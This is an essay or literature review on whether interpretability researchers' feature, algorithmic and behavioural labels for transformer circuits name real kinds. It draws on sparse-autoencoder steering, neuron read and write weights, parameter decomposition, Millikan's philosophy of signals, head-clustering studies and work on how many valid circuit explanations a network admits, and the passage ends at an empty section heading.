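*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested both what triggers latents in Llama 3.1 8B and what steering the same latents does. It reproduced some of the successes that made sparse autoencoders popular. A coffee latent in layer 18 activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and steering against it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. A more abstract latent for regret and sadness also behaved as its description suggested.

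An automated labeller described another latent, in layer 29, as "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The description was wrong, but the latent's trigger and effect matched, since both concerned words that begin with "coff". The example is therefore evidence against the labelling method and doesn't show that detection and action are separate.

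A latent described as "references to pigeons and airborne topics" is a better example of a mismatch. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", but amplifying it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at all three strengths the researchers tried. Amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at first, and to tennis only at twice the strength. The soccer answer may mean little, because the model chose its words partly at random and a small disturbance could have changed the answer.

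Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such mismatches are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern about relying on steering for safety. That is reasonable, but a few failures can't show whether detectors and controls form two groups.

### Facts and operations

The experiments on triggers and effects do not test the algorithmic label. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, where they distinguish *value-like* latents from *pointer-like* latents. Value-like latents carry a fact, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word.

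To find value-like latents in Gemma 2 2B, they searched for a small set that would make the model place Paris in Japan when given values from a prompt about Tokyo, without changing other facts about Paris. For pointer-like latents, they used tasks such as copying from random words or applying rules about made-up categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and kept latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts. No latent appeared in both sets. In one autoencoder, removing nine pointer-like latents cut accuracy on a task of looking up labels for random words from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at about 94%.

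The two selection methods made overlap unlikely, which could explain the apparent division between features and algorithms. A latent that is equally active for Paris and Tokyo can't distinguish them, so the first method would not select it. The second method favours latents that are active regardless of the words. Hoang and colleagues caution that the result applies only to the latents they selected, not to the whole dictionary.

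They then removed each latent in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents with enough data had effects that fell into a fairly simple pattern, compared with only 6 of the 239 pointer-like cases. The low pointer-like figure makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits even if the operation is the same. Hardly any latents in either group pushed the output in one consistent direction. The difference between the groups is evidence that knowing a latent's role can help predict its effects, although many latents in both groups showed no definable pattern.

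### Both sides are features

The circuit in Haiku is the best evidence so far for a division of labour, but the division is between features that detect and features that act. The "can't answer" features promote an apology, but they also have a recognisable trigger, since they are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or admits that it lacks information. The harmfulness and refusal directions may divide detecting and acting in a similar way.

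The circuit's algorithm is to decline unless the name is familiar. It consists of the connections between features, not of any group of features. The "can't answer" features receive input by default, and a familiar name triggers inhibition that overrides it. Researchers could keep every feature and still destroy the algorithm by reversing that inhibition, so that familiar names made the model decline.

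A defender of the three labels could call the name detectors a feature circuit and the "can't answer" features a behavioural circuit. But if researchers traced the behavioural circuit for declining backwards from the output, as they did with the indirect-object circuit, it would include the name detectors, because changing them can change whether the model declines. The whole circuit would then fit all three labels, even though its parts do different jobs.

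## Why one part can fit several labels

An ordinary part of a transformer can fit several labels because nearly every part responds to some pattern in the activations it receives and adds something as a result. In Haiku, for example, some features detect an unfamiliar name and others promote an apology, but every feature in both groups has a trigger and an effect. Analysts tend to give a part a feature label when they study what it responds to and a behavioural label when they study what it adds. The algorithmic label suits the rule that connects the two, or a chain of parts in which each takes an earlier part's output as input.

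### The two sides of a neuron

An MLP neuron has a list of input weights, *r*, with which it reads the residual stream, and a list of output weights, *w*, which it writes back. If the stream holds the activation *x*, the whole layer adds

Σᵢ *f*(*r*ᵢ · *x*) *w*ᵢ

where *f* is the nonlinear function and the sum runs over the neurons. (A constant term is left out.) The input weights determine how active each neuron is, and the output weights determine what it contributes when it is active. Nothing in the formula ties the two lists together, so training can change one without the other.

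Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, were among the first to study both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron outputs. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. For ten neurons per layer, graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most, and they found at least one recurring pattern for each one. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. To find the word a neuron promoted most, the researchers multiplied its output weights by the matrix that produces the logits and took the highest-scoring word. They then checked whether that word came next in the text that activated the neuron most.

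In the first ten layers, the word a neuron promoted most almost never matched the word that followed its strongest trigger. From the eleventh layer, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. A few neurons matched much more often. One in layer 15 promoted "part", and "part" followed 92% of its 50 strongest triggers, such as text ending in "owing in large". For that neuron, "detects phrases that end in *part*" and "makes the model write *part*" are almost the same description.

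The low rate elsewhere is weak evidence that most neurons detect one thing and do something unrelated, because the test required an exact match with one word out of about 270,000. Geva and colleagues also point out that the output matrix may not be able to read what lower layers write. A neuron there presumably affects the output through later layers, so its effect depends on what those layers do with its contribution. Contributions also mix within a layer. In at least 68% of the cases examined, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

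Researchers disagree on whether "feature" refers to the input side or the output side. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula but calls the output weights "feature vectors", whereas the curve detectors count as features because of what activates them.

A latent in a sparse autoencoder also has a direction it reads, set by the encoder, and a direction it writes, set by the decoder. Researchers who collect the texts that activate a latent are studying its encoder direction, while those who steer with it are adding its decoder direction to the model. This is one way a latent described as "pigeons" can have an effect that has little to do with pigeons. But the autoencoder is not part of the model. Its latents write only to a reconstruction of the activation they read, so a latent affects the model only when someone puts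 the reconstruction or the decoder direction back in. The features in Haiku's replacement model are more like neurons, because they read the inputs to the MLP layers and write a substitute for the outputs.

### Cutting a weight matrix into pieces

Someone who wanted to rescue the three labels might hope to find smaller parts, each with a single role. The simplest piece of a weight matrix is an outer product,

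*M* = *w* *r*ᵀ

which multiplies every entry of *w* by every entry of *r*. Applied to an activation, it gives

*Mx* = *w* (*r* · *x*)

so it measures how far *x* lies along *r* and writes that much of *w*. Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the piece reads *r* = (1, 2) and writes *w* = (3, −1). The rows of *M* are then (3, 6) and (−1, −2). If the activation *x* is (2, 1), then *r* · *x* is 4 and the piece writes 4*w* = (12, −4). If *x* is (2, −1), then *r* · *x* is 0 and the piece writes nothing. Its output is always a multiple of (3, −1).

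We can now change *w* and *r* separately. If we change *w* to (0, 1), the piece responds to the same activations by the same amounts, but (2, 1) now produces (0, 4). If we restore *w* and change *r* to (1, 0), the piece writes along its old direction but responds to different activations. For example, (2, −1) used to produce (0, 0) and now produces (6, −2).

The two sides are independent, but a piece needs both, because if either *r* or *w* is zero, every entry of *M* is zero. The exceptions are a network's constant terms, which add the same thing whatever the input.

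Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every two-entry activation unchanged, is the sum of a piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and a piece that reads and writes (0, 1). Any other two perpendicular unit vectors would also work. We therefore can't tell from the algebra alone how to divide a matrix into separate mechanisms.

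*Parameter decomposition* adds requirements that narrow the choice. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version of it to a small four-layer language model. They trained a set of rank-one pieces to add up to the model's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one prediction. The unneeded pieces also had to be removable in any combination, including those that an adversarial search had picked to do the most damage. This requirement is meant to rule out pieces that merely memorise particular inputs. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any position in a text. It did not use more pieces when they allowed it more, whereas larger dictionaries of features tend to split their features further.

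Braun and colleagues also edited one side of a piece, as in the example above. This piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o". The piece kept the same triggers but had a new behaviour, and the model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces. The researchers describe this example as cherry-picked. An add-on to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, changed the emoticons with fewer side effects.

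The decomposition is only approximate. With the unneeded pieces wholly or partly removed, the model predicted text about as well as it had 8% to 27% of the way through training, depending on how the researchers removed them. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of these pieces whose removal drastically changed the model's predictions. The pieces may not be the network's natural parts, but any other rank-one pieces would also have two sides.

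### The argument from overlap

The simplest case against the three labels runs as follows:

1. Real kinds exclude one another, so nothing belongs to two of them.
2. Some circuits carry two of the labels.
3. Therefore the labels do not name real kinds.

The conclusion is a little too strong even if both premises are true. If some circuits are both feature circuits and behavioural circuits, at most one of those two labels names a real kind. The refusal direction seems to combine feature and behaviour, modular addition combines feature and algorithm, and the indirect-object circuit combines algorithm and behaviour. Since every pair overlaps, one of the three labels could still name a real kind, but not two.

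Real kinds can overlap, as a flea is both an insect and a parasite. The fact that one circuit can fit several labels is therefore an objection only to the view that every circuit belongs to exactly one of the three kinds.

A defender of the three categories can instead deny that any circuit really fits two labels. On this view, a circuit that seems to fit two is made of smaller parts, and closer study will show that each part fits only one. The five cases differ in how well they support this view.

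| Case | What it responds to | What it promotes | What a finer division gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | An earlier copy of the current token | The token that followed that copy | One matrix that finds the position and one that copies, neither of which works alone |
| Refusal direction | Requests that the model should decline | The words of a refusal | A direction for harm and a direction for refusal |
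| Modular addition | Two numbers | Their sum | Positions on circles, and the weights that combine them |
| Indirect-object circuit | A repeated name | The other name | Heads with general jobs, some of which also serve other tasks |
| Name recognition in Haiku | Whether a name is familiar | An answer or an apology | Features that detect names and features that promote an apology |

Refusal and name recognition best support the view that the labels name real kinds. In both cases, researchers found one part that mainly tracks a property of the request and another that mainly affects the reply. An analyst who had given the whole circuit two labels might reasonably give each part just one.

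Dividing the modular addition circuit more finely only separates the network's states from the weights that connect them, as it would in any circuit. It doesn't produce a feature circuit and a separate algorithmic one.

An induction head can be divided into a matrix that detects and a matrix that copies, but detection requires a query to match a key. Another result from Braun and colleagues shows why this matters for labelling. One of the pieces that produce queries was active on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs, such as "seems". It usually affected the model's predictions only when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, because only then was there a matching key. Judged by its activity alone, the piece detects verbs, but in the circuit it helps to detect phrases such as "there is", so an analyst who labelled it in isolation would get the feature wrong.

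In the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, the labels apply at different levels. The behavioural label describes the whole circuit, while the heads inside it have names that describe procedures, such as "duplicate-token head" and "name mover". If the circuit is divided, none of its parts is itself a behavioural circuit.

Finer division removes some double labels, so the premise that some circuits carry two labels is less secure than it first appears. But every part produced so far still has both a read side and a write side, and the outer product shows why further division won't change this. Even so, a part with two sides may not deserve two labels. Nobody will call a neuron a feature detector if it responds to an uninterpretable mixture of things, and if later layers cancel what it writes, it has little or no effect on the network's behaviour.

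### Signals that describe and direct

Philosophers have studied a similar overlap in animal signals. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list tells a shopper what to buy and the bag doesn't match it, the bag is wrong, but if the list is an inventory of the bag, the list is wrong. Millikan argues that some representations direct and describe at once, and names them after the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* with a head at each end.

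The main example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food, and it also directs, because its function is to bring the chicks there to eat. The chicks presumably go straight from the call to the action, without forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do. For Millikan, this direct connection makes the call more primitive than a description added to an instruction. By contrast, a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet only describes, because what it leads to depends on what else the person wants and believes. It may lead the person to fetch the umbrella on a wet day or to conclude that a friend has returned it.

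The best-known disputed case comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), for which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. One group of fibres responded to small, dark, moving objects. The researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers" (quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*).

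Philosophers have argued ever since about what the signal represents, which could be a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving. A frog will leap at a dangled piece of meat, so the signal doesn't single out flies. On Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the signal's meaning depends on the system that uses it, here the one that shoots out the tongue. That system evolved because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when food was there, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place. *How Frogs See the World* objects that this fits the science badly, because the best explanations of the frog's behaviour mention small, dark, moving things and don't need the concept of "frog food".

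All of these answers treat the signal as a description. It might instead mean "snap", but the 1959 experiment could hardly have shown that. The frogs lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, so the researchers could find out what activated the fibres but not what the fibres made a frog do. Schürg-Pfeiffer later came closer in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, which studied neurons further along, in a part of the brain that receives signals from the eye. These neurons responded best to prey, such as worm-like objects, and fired before the toad turned and snapped. Their peak firing rate also depended on the toad's motivation and attention, which would be odd if they only signalled what was in view. If such a signal leads straight to snapping and has no other use, it meets Millikan's condition, and we don't need to choose between "prey" and "snap".

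In the philosopher David Lewis's simple model of signals, a sender observes one of two states and sends one of two messages, and a receiver responds with one of two acts. Franke explains in *Signal meaning* that when the messages reliably pair each state with the right act, every message has both an indicative meaning, which is the set of states in which the sender uses it, and an imperative meaning, which is the set of acts it triggers. These correspond closely to the read side and the write side of a neuron.

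The correspondence also raises a problem. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that on Millikan's kind of theory, every representation both describes and directs. On such a theory, a representation always has a user, and the user always has a job. If guiding that job is enough to make a representation directive, then even the belief about the umbrella directs. Similarly, if having a write side were enough to make a neuron an instruction, every active neuron would be one, and we would learn nothing from calling something an instruction. Requiring a direct connection to action avoids this, but Artiga disputes whether Millikan's theory can justify that requirement.

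### Which parts pass Millikan's test

Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models have anything like the difference between believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire. Millikan's condition suggests a practical way to look for such a difference. A state that always leads to the same kind of output may both describe and direct, while a state whose effect depends on what the model is currently doing is more like the belief about the umbrella.

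Millikan's theory applies only to things with functions, which usually come from natural selection but can also come from learning. It seems reasonable to count training as a source of functions, since it keeps the weights that improved the model's output, but this extends the theory beyond what it was built for.

The harmfulness direction is the clearest example of a state that only describes. In the models where the reply-inversion test worked, its effect depended on the question, so those models could use the same information for different tasks. The refusal direction is more like the hen's call, since it pushed the models towards "No" even when that was the wrong answer. It clearly directs, but what it describes is harder to specify because models refuse for many different reasons.

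In the indirect-object circuit, the signal from the S-inhibition heads fits Millikan's description well. It carries information about where the repeated name is and turns the name movers' attention away from it. It had a similar effect on mover heads when the choices were colours. The action it produces is a step inside the network rather than an output word, but Millikan also allows for signals between parts of an organism.

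An induction head that copies a token straight to the output also passes the test. Its output carries the information that "Dursley" followed the last "Mrs", and directly raises the logit of "Dursley". In the indirect-object circuit, however, other heads use the output of induction heads to avoid a name, so the output there is more like information with several possible uses. The same type of head may therefore pass the test in one circuit and fail it in another.

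In modular addition, the position of the first number on its circle cannot direct the output by itself, because the right answer also depends on the second number. The combined position, which represents the sum, is used directly to compute the logits. The circuit begins with states that only represent the inputs and ends with one that may both represent the sum and direct the output. This pattern is probably common, since states near the output have fewer other uses.

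Name recognition is the hardest case to classify. When Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other researchers, the familiar-name features had apparently suppressed the apology even though the model did not have a correct answer. This looks like a direct connection. But in Gemma, the latent for unfamiliar names also changed how much certain heads attended to the name, so it had at least two effects. The features would count as describing if a model can also use them to answer when asked whether it recognises a name, but nobody has tested this.

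### Aspects of every part, or roles

Two plausible ways to understand the labels remain. The first is that they name aspects of every working circuit: what it responds to, what it produces, and the procedure that leads from one to the other. On this reading, the same circuit can fit the feature, algorithmic or behavioural label, depending on which aspect we describe. This reading explains why overlaps are so easy to find, and why even the smallest pieces of a matrix have both an input side and an output side.

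On the other reading, the labels name roles that some parts fill much more than others. Every nerve cell receives and sends signals, but physiologists still distinguish sensory neurons, which carry signals from the sense organs, from motor neurons, which drive muscles. Most neurons lie between the two. The distinction depends on the connections to sense organs and muscles, so it holds even though motor neurons also have inputs. In a network, the features that detect names would be comparable to sensory neurons and the "can't answer" features to motor neurons. The scores that Arad and colleagues gave to latents also support this reading, since few latents scored high for both their triggers and their effects, although this is partly due to how the scores were designed.

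The second reading is compatible with every part having two sides, because the sides may differ greatly in how much they explain. Braun and colleagues found a clear example in the second layer. One query piece mattered at 96.7% of positions and a key piece at 99.8%, so knowing that either was active gives almost no information about the text. Together they make several attention heads attend to the preceding few tokens, and removing their interaction largely destroyed that attention. The pair has a read side in the mathematical sense, but it detects hardly anything and promotes no particular word. It moves whatever other parts have written, which makes it a good fit for "algorithmic" if that label names a role.

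However, the comparison with nerve cells may make the labels seem more justified than they are. A sensory neuron has a fixed place between a sense organ and the rest of the nervous system. In a transformer, every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it, so a part in an early layer can affect the output directly, and a part in a late layer can respond to the original token. The architecture does not force parts to specialise in detecting or acting. Any such specialisation must come from training, and it may be weak or present only in some models.

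## Whether the parts sort themselves without labels

If training produces distinct kinds of parts, the parts should fall into groups even when nobody supplies the categories, and different methods should find roughly the same groups. Researchers have looked for such groups mainly in small models, and for reasons unrelated to feature, algorithmic and behavioural circuits.

### Attention heads that develop alike

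Barez and colleagues cite Saphra's 2023 argument that someone who studies only a network's final weights may misjudge what a structure does or where it came from. An alternative is to follow each part through training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) does this for the attention heads of a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers.

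Their measure, the *local learning coefficient*, reflects how precisely training has to set the weights. Suppose a head had a single weight *w* whose best value was 0, and any other value added *w*² to the loss. The values that add less than *t* lie between −√*t* and √*t*, a range of width 2√*t*. Halving *t* multiplies that width by 2^(−1/2), and the coefficient is the ½ in the exponent. If the added loss were *w*⁴, the loss would be flatter around 0 and the same calculation would give ¼. A low coefficient therefore means that many settings work almost equally well, so it takes little information to specify a good one.

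A real head has many weights, so the researchers estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to them while holding the rest of the network fixed. The more the loss typically rose, the higher the estimate. They repeated this throughout training to trace each head's complexity over time. For each head, they joined one curve for general text and one for computer code, then used standard clustering methods to group the heads in each layer by their combined curves.

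They also sorted the heads by function. Some were induction heads or previous-token heads, and one was a current-token head, in which each token attends to itself. They called the rest *multigram heads*, because removing them mainly hurt prediction of common sequences, including ones with gaps such as "neither … nor".

In the second layer, every clustering method separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups, the multigram heads split into pairs. One pair specialised in closing brackets and similar constructions, but the difference between the other two pairs was not obvious from their behaviour. In the first layer, with two groups, the current-token head, both previous-token heads and one unusual multigram head were grouped together. The groups were largely the same in three more networks with different random starting weights, although a few heads were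 misplaced. Each layer had only eight curves, too few for the standard measures of cluster quality to help much, so the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

The main division is between heads that follow a short rule and heads that have memorised many sequences. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher final coefficients. "Algorithmic" would fairly describe the rule-following heads, but the memorising heads are not feature circuits or behavioural circuits in any special sense. A head that has memorised "neither … nor" responds to "neither" and promotes "nor", so its trigger and effect are as clear as those of an induction head. Since the coefficient measures complexity, the groups were always likely to differ in complexity.

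The training text could also explain why some heads develop together. Barez and colleagues report that language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on word frequency. Two heads that deal with equally common patterns might have similar curves for that reason alone.

### What each head helps to predict

Several of the same researchers later grouped heads by the tokens they help to predict. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the *susceptibility* of a head to a particular token in its context. They again make small random changes to the weights. If the changes to a head that make the model worse in general also make this token less likely, the head presumably helps to predict it, and its susceptibility is negative. If they make the token more likely, the head was working against it, and its susceptibility is positive. Roughly,

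χ = −Cov(*L*, ℓ − *L*)

where *L* is the model's average loss, ℓ is its loss on this token, and Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together as the weights change.

Baker and colleagues calculated this for every head in the same small transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. The first pattern, in which all the heads behaved alike, mostly reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head from all the other heads. The same division appeared in four separately trained networks.

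So the analysis recovered a known circuit without information about which heads belonged to it. But this pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer. The match also depends a little on the definition of the circuit. The textbook account does not need a current-token head, but *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines the circuit to include it.

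An analyst who believed in separate kinds might call a previous-token head part of a feature circuit, because it records which token came before, and call an induction head algorithmic or behavioural. The analysis put both heads in the same group because they help predict the same tokens, so it found the members of one circuit rather than a kind of circuit.

Wang, Baker and colleagues turned the same measurements into a map. Each point is a token in its context, and tokens with similar susceptibilities across the sixteen heads lie close together. They drew the map at several stages of training, and the points formed a long, thin shape. When they coloured the points by eight patterns they had defined beforehand, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, the colours formed stripes. The shape thickened as the induction circuit formed, because tokens in repeated sequences moved away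 from the others.

The map also had a fin that nobody had been looking for, made up of spaces that follow other spaces, with longer runs towards the edge. The researchers infer that the model counts spaces, but they do not know how, and no small set of heads obviously does the counting. An analyst could describe this as a feature (the number of preceding spaces) or a behaviour (predicting another space), but not yet as an algorithm. Maps of this type can distort distances, so the fin is only a reason to investigate further.

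*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) replaced the map with a clustering algorithm and moved to a larger model, Pythia-14M. It linked each of 780,000 tokens in context to its nearest neighbours, then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, and found 510. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into two groups, and those that marked italics fell into a third. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a group when they followed a subject. In models up to a hundred times larger, the same groups held together much better than random sets of tokens.

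Each group pairs a type of context with a type of next token, so it describes both what the model responds to and what it predicts. The method could hardly have separated the two, since every point consists of a context and the token that follows it. It also groups text directly and the model's parts only indirectly. So does a method by Rai, Geva and Yao, which collects prompts that a model seems to process similarly, without using task labels, and then finds a circuit for each collection. Their method can suggest that one behaviour has several mechanisms, but it does not sort those mechanisms into kinds.

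### Depth and subject matter

Depth in the network matches the three labels more closely than any of these groups does. The latents that Arad and colleagues scored tended to have high input scores in early layers and high output scores in late ones. All of them came from the residual stream, so the pattern may differ in attention heads and MLP layers. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work on separately trained GPT-2 models, which consistently found neurons in later layers that suppress particular sets of tokens.

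Some sorting by depth would probably happen in any transformer. A part in the first layer has little to respond to except the tokens, because the network has not computed anything more abstract yet. A part in the last layer can affect the output only directly, because no later layer can use what it computes. Depth is a matter of degree, so an analyst has to choose where the early parts end and the late parts begin. Sorting by depth also leaves no obvious place for algorithmic circuits, since both the induction circuit and the indirect-object circuit span more than one layer.

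Other divisions follow subject matter and cut across all three labels. Many of Gordon and colleagues' groups belong to mathematics, computer code or web pages. In the two-layer transformer, the two induction heads had nearly the same complexity on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. When the researchers removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

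### How far the methods agree

Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 groups with sparse-autoencoder latents from a slightly larger model, Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a latent was unusually active on the tokens in one group and mostly inactive on tokens from other groups. They found a match for 259 groups (50.8%). Susceptibilities come from changing the weights, so this comparison is a more independent check than one between two autoencoders.

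The researchers caution against reading too much into the figure. Each token belongs to only one group but can activate several latents, so a perfect match was not possible. The agreement may also come from the text. If two methods are both sensitive to dates and brackets, they will find them in a collection full of them, however the model organises its parts. The methods do not always agree, either. Baker and colleagues compared their measure of suppression with the standard method, which identifies suppressing neurons by their direct effect on the logits, and found no simple relation in preliminary results.

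Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The traditional type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the latents, was more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of them active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

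Dictionaries of different sizes also differ, because a latent in a small dictionary tends to split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a single latent for commas might become one for commas in lists and another for commas in code. This is only a difference in level of detail, but the disagreement Paulo and Belrose found is harder to explain away, because their dictionaries were the same size and differed only by chance.

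Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and to predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. But they were not simply noise, because separate runs found the same low-dimensional spaces and divided them into different latents. The space may then be a real part of the network's organisation even though the individual latents are not. Analysts label individual latents, so in these cases what they label depends on the training run.

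### Forty-five thousand explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

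There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps. One procedure checks whether at least one of the inputs A and B is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either check passes. The two procedures always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by removing everything outside a candidate circuit and keeping the candidate if it still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. For each one, they looked for logical steps that fitted the neurons' activations, and often found more than one set. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. An analyst can read the neuron as "A or B" by counting activations of 1 and 2 as true, or as "A and B" by counting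 only 2 as true. Each circuit had about 536 complete interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two XOR procedures and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the procedure with its value for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both procedures passed without error, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

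All these explanations describe the same behaviour, but they differ on what the neurons represent and which algorithm the network runs. These two differences are linked, because changing "or" to "and" also changes a step of the algorithm. Features and method were similarly linked in modular addition.

### Whether larger models are less ambiguous

But tiny networks may be unusually ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues tested this by varying the width of the hidden layers. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. But when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions. A language model has vastly more neurons and also vastly more to do, so the first result suggests it would have more interpreted circuits than a tiny network, while the second suggests it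 would have fewer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour in large language models. The number of possible sets of connections is enormous, and many of them add up to nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, these small differences will not change it. The theorem proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a behaviour, but not that the model relies on each of them.

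In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier. For each model, they ran an automated search three times on tokens from each of four frequency bands and on a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, even when they came from repeated searches on the same band. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

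Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in all six models where separate parts handled the two rules. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits did not do the same job.

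Groups of neurons can be ambiguous too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

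Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, then when the model is confident, an analyst can expect a more definite answer about which neurons matter.

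### Stricter tests and compatible answers

Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network that copies its input to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either part alone would be enough, so there are two smallest circuits, but neither predicts what happens when a researcher changes one part. The table shows the outputs when the input is 1.

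| Change | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts agrees with the network in every row. Researchers cannot try every such change in a language model, but one well-chosen test can still rule out a plausible explanation. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important when a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the original 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. These neurons supply nearly the same signal whatever the question, so there is no evidence that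 they represent a particular city, although an analyst who ran only the first test might have called them a feature circuit for capitals.

Sometimes several explanations are correct at once. A neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 carries the information for both "A or B" and "A and B". The two explanations conflict only if they are claims about which value later neurons use. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has formulations that use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. They accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control a network.

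Pluralists cannot dismiss the XOR result so easily, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. The three labels are easier to reconcile, because a description of what a circuit detects is compatible with a description of what it makes the model do.

### What a positive result would look like

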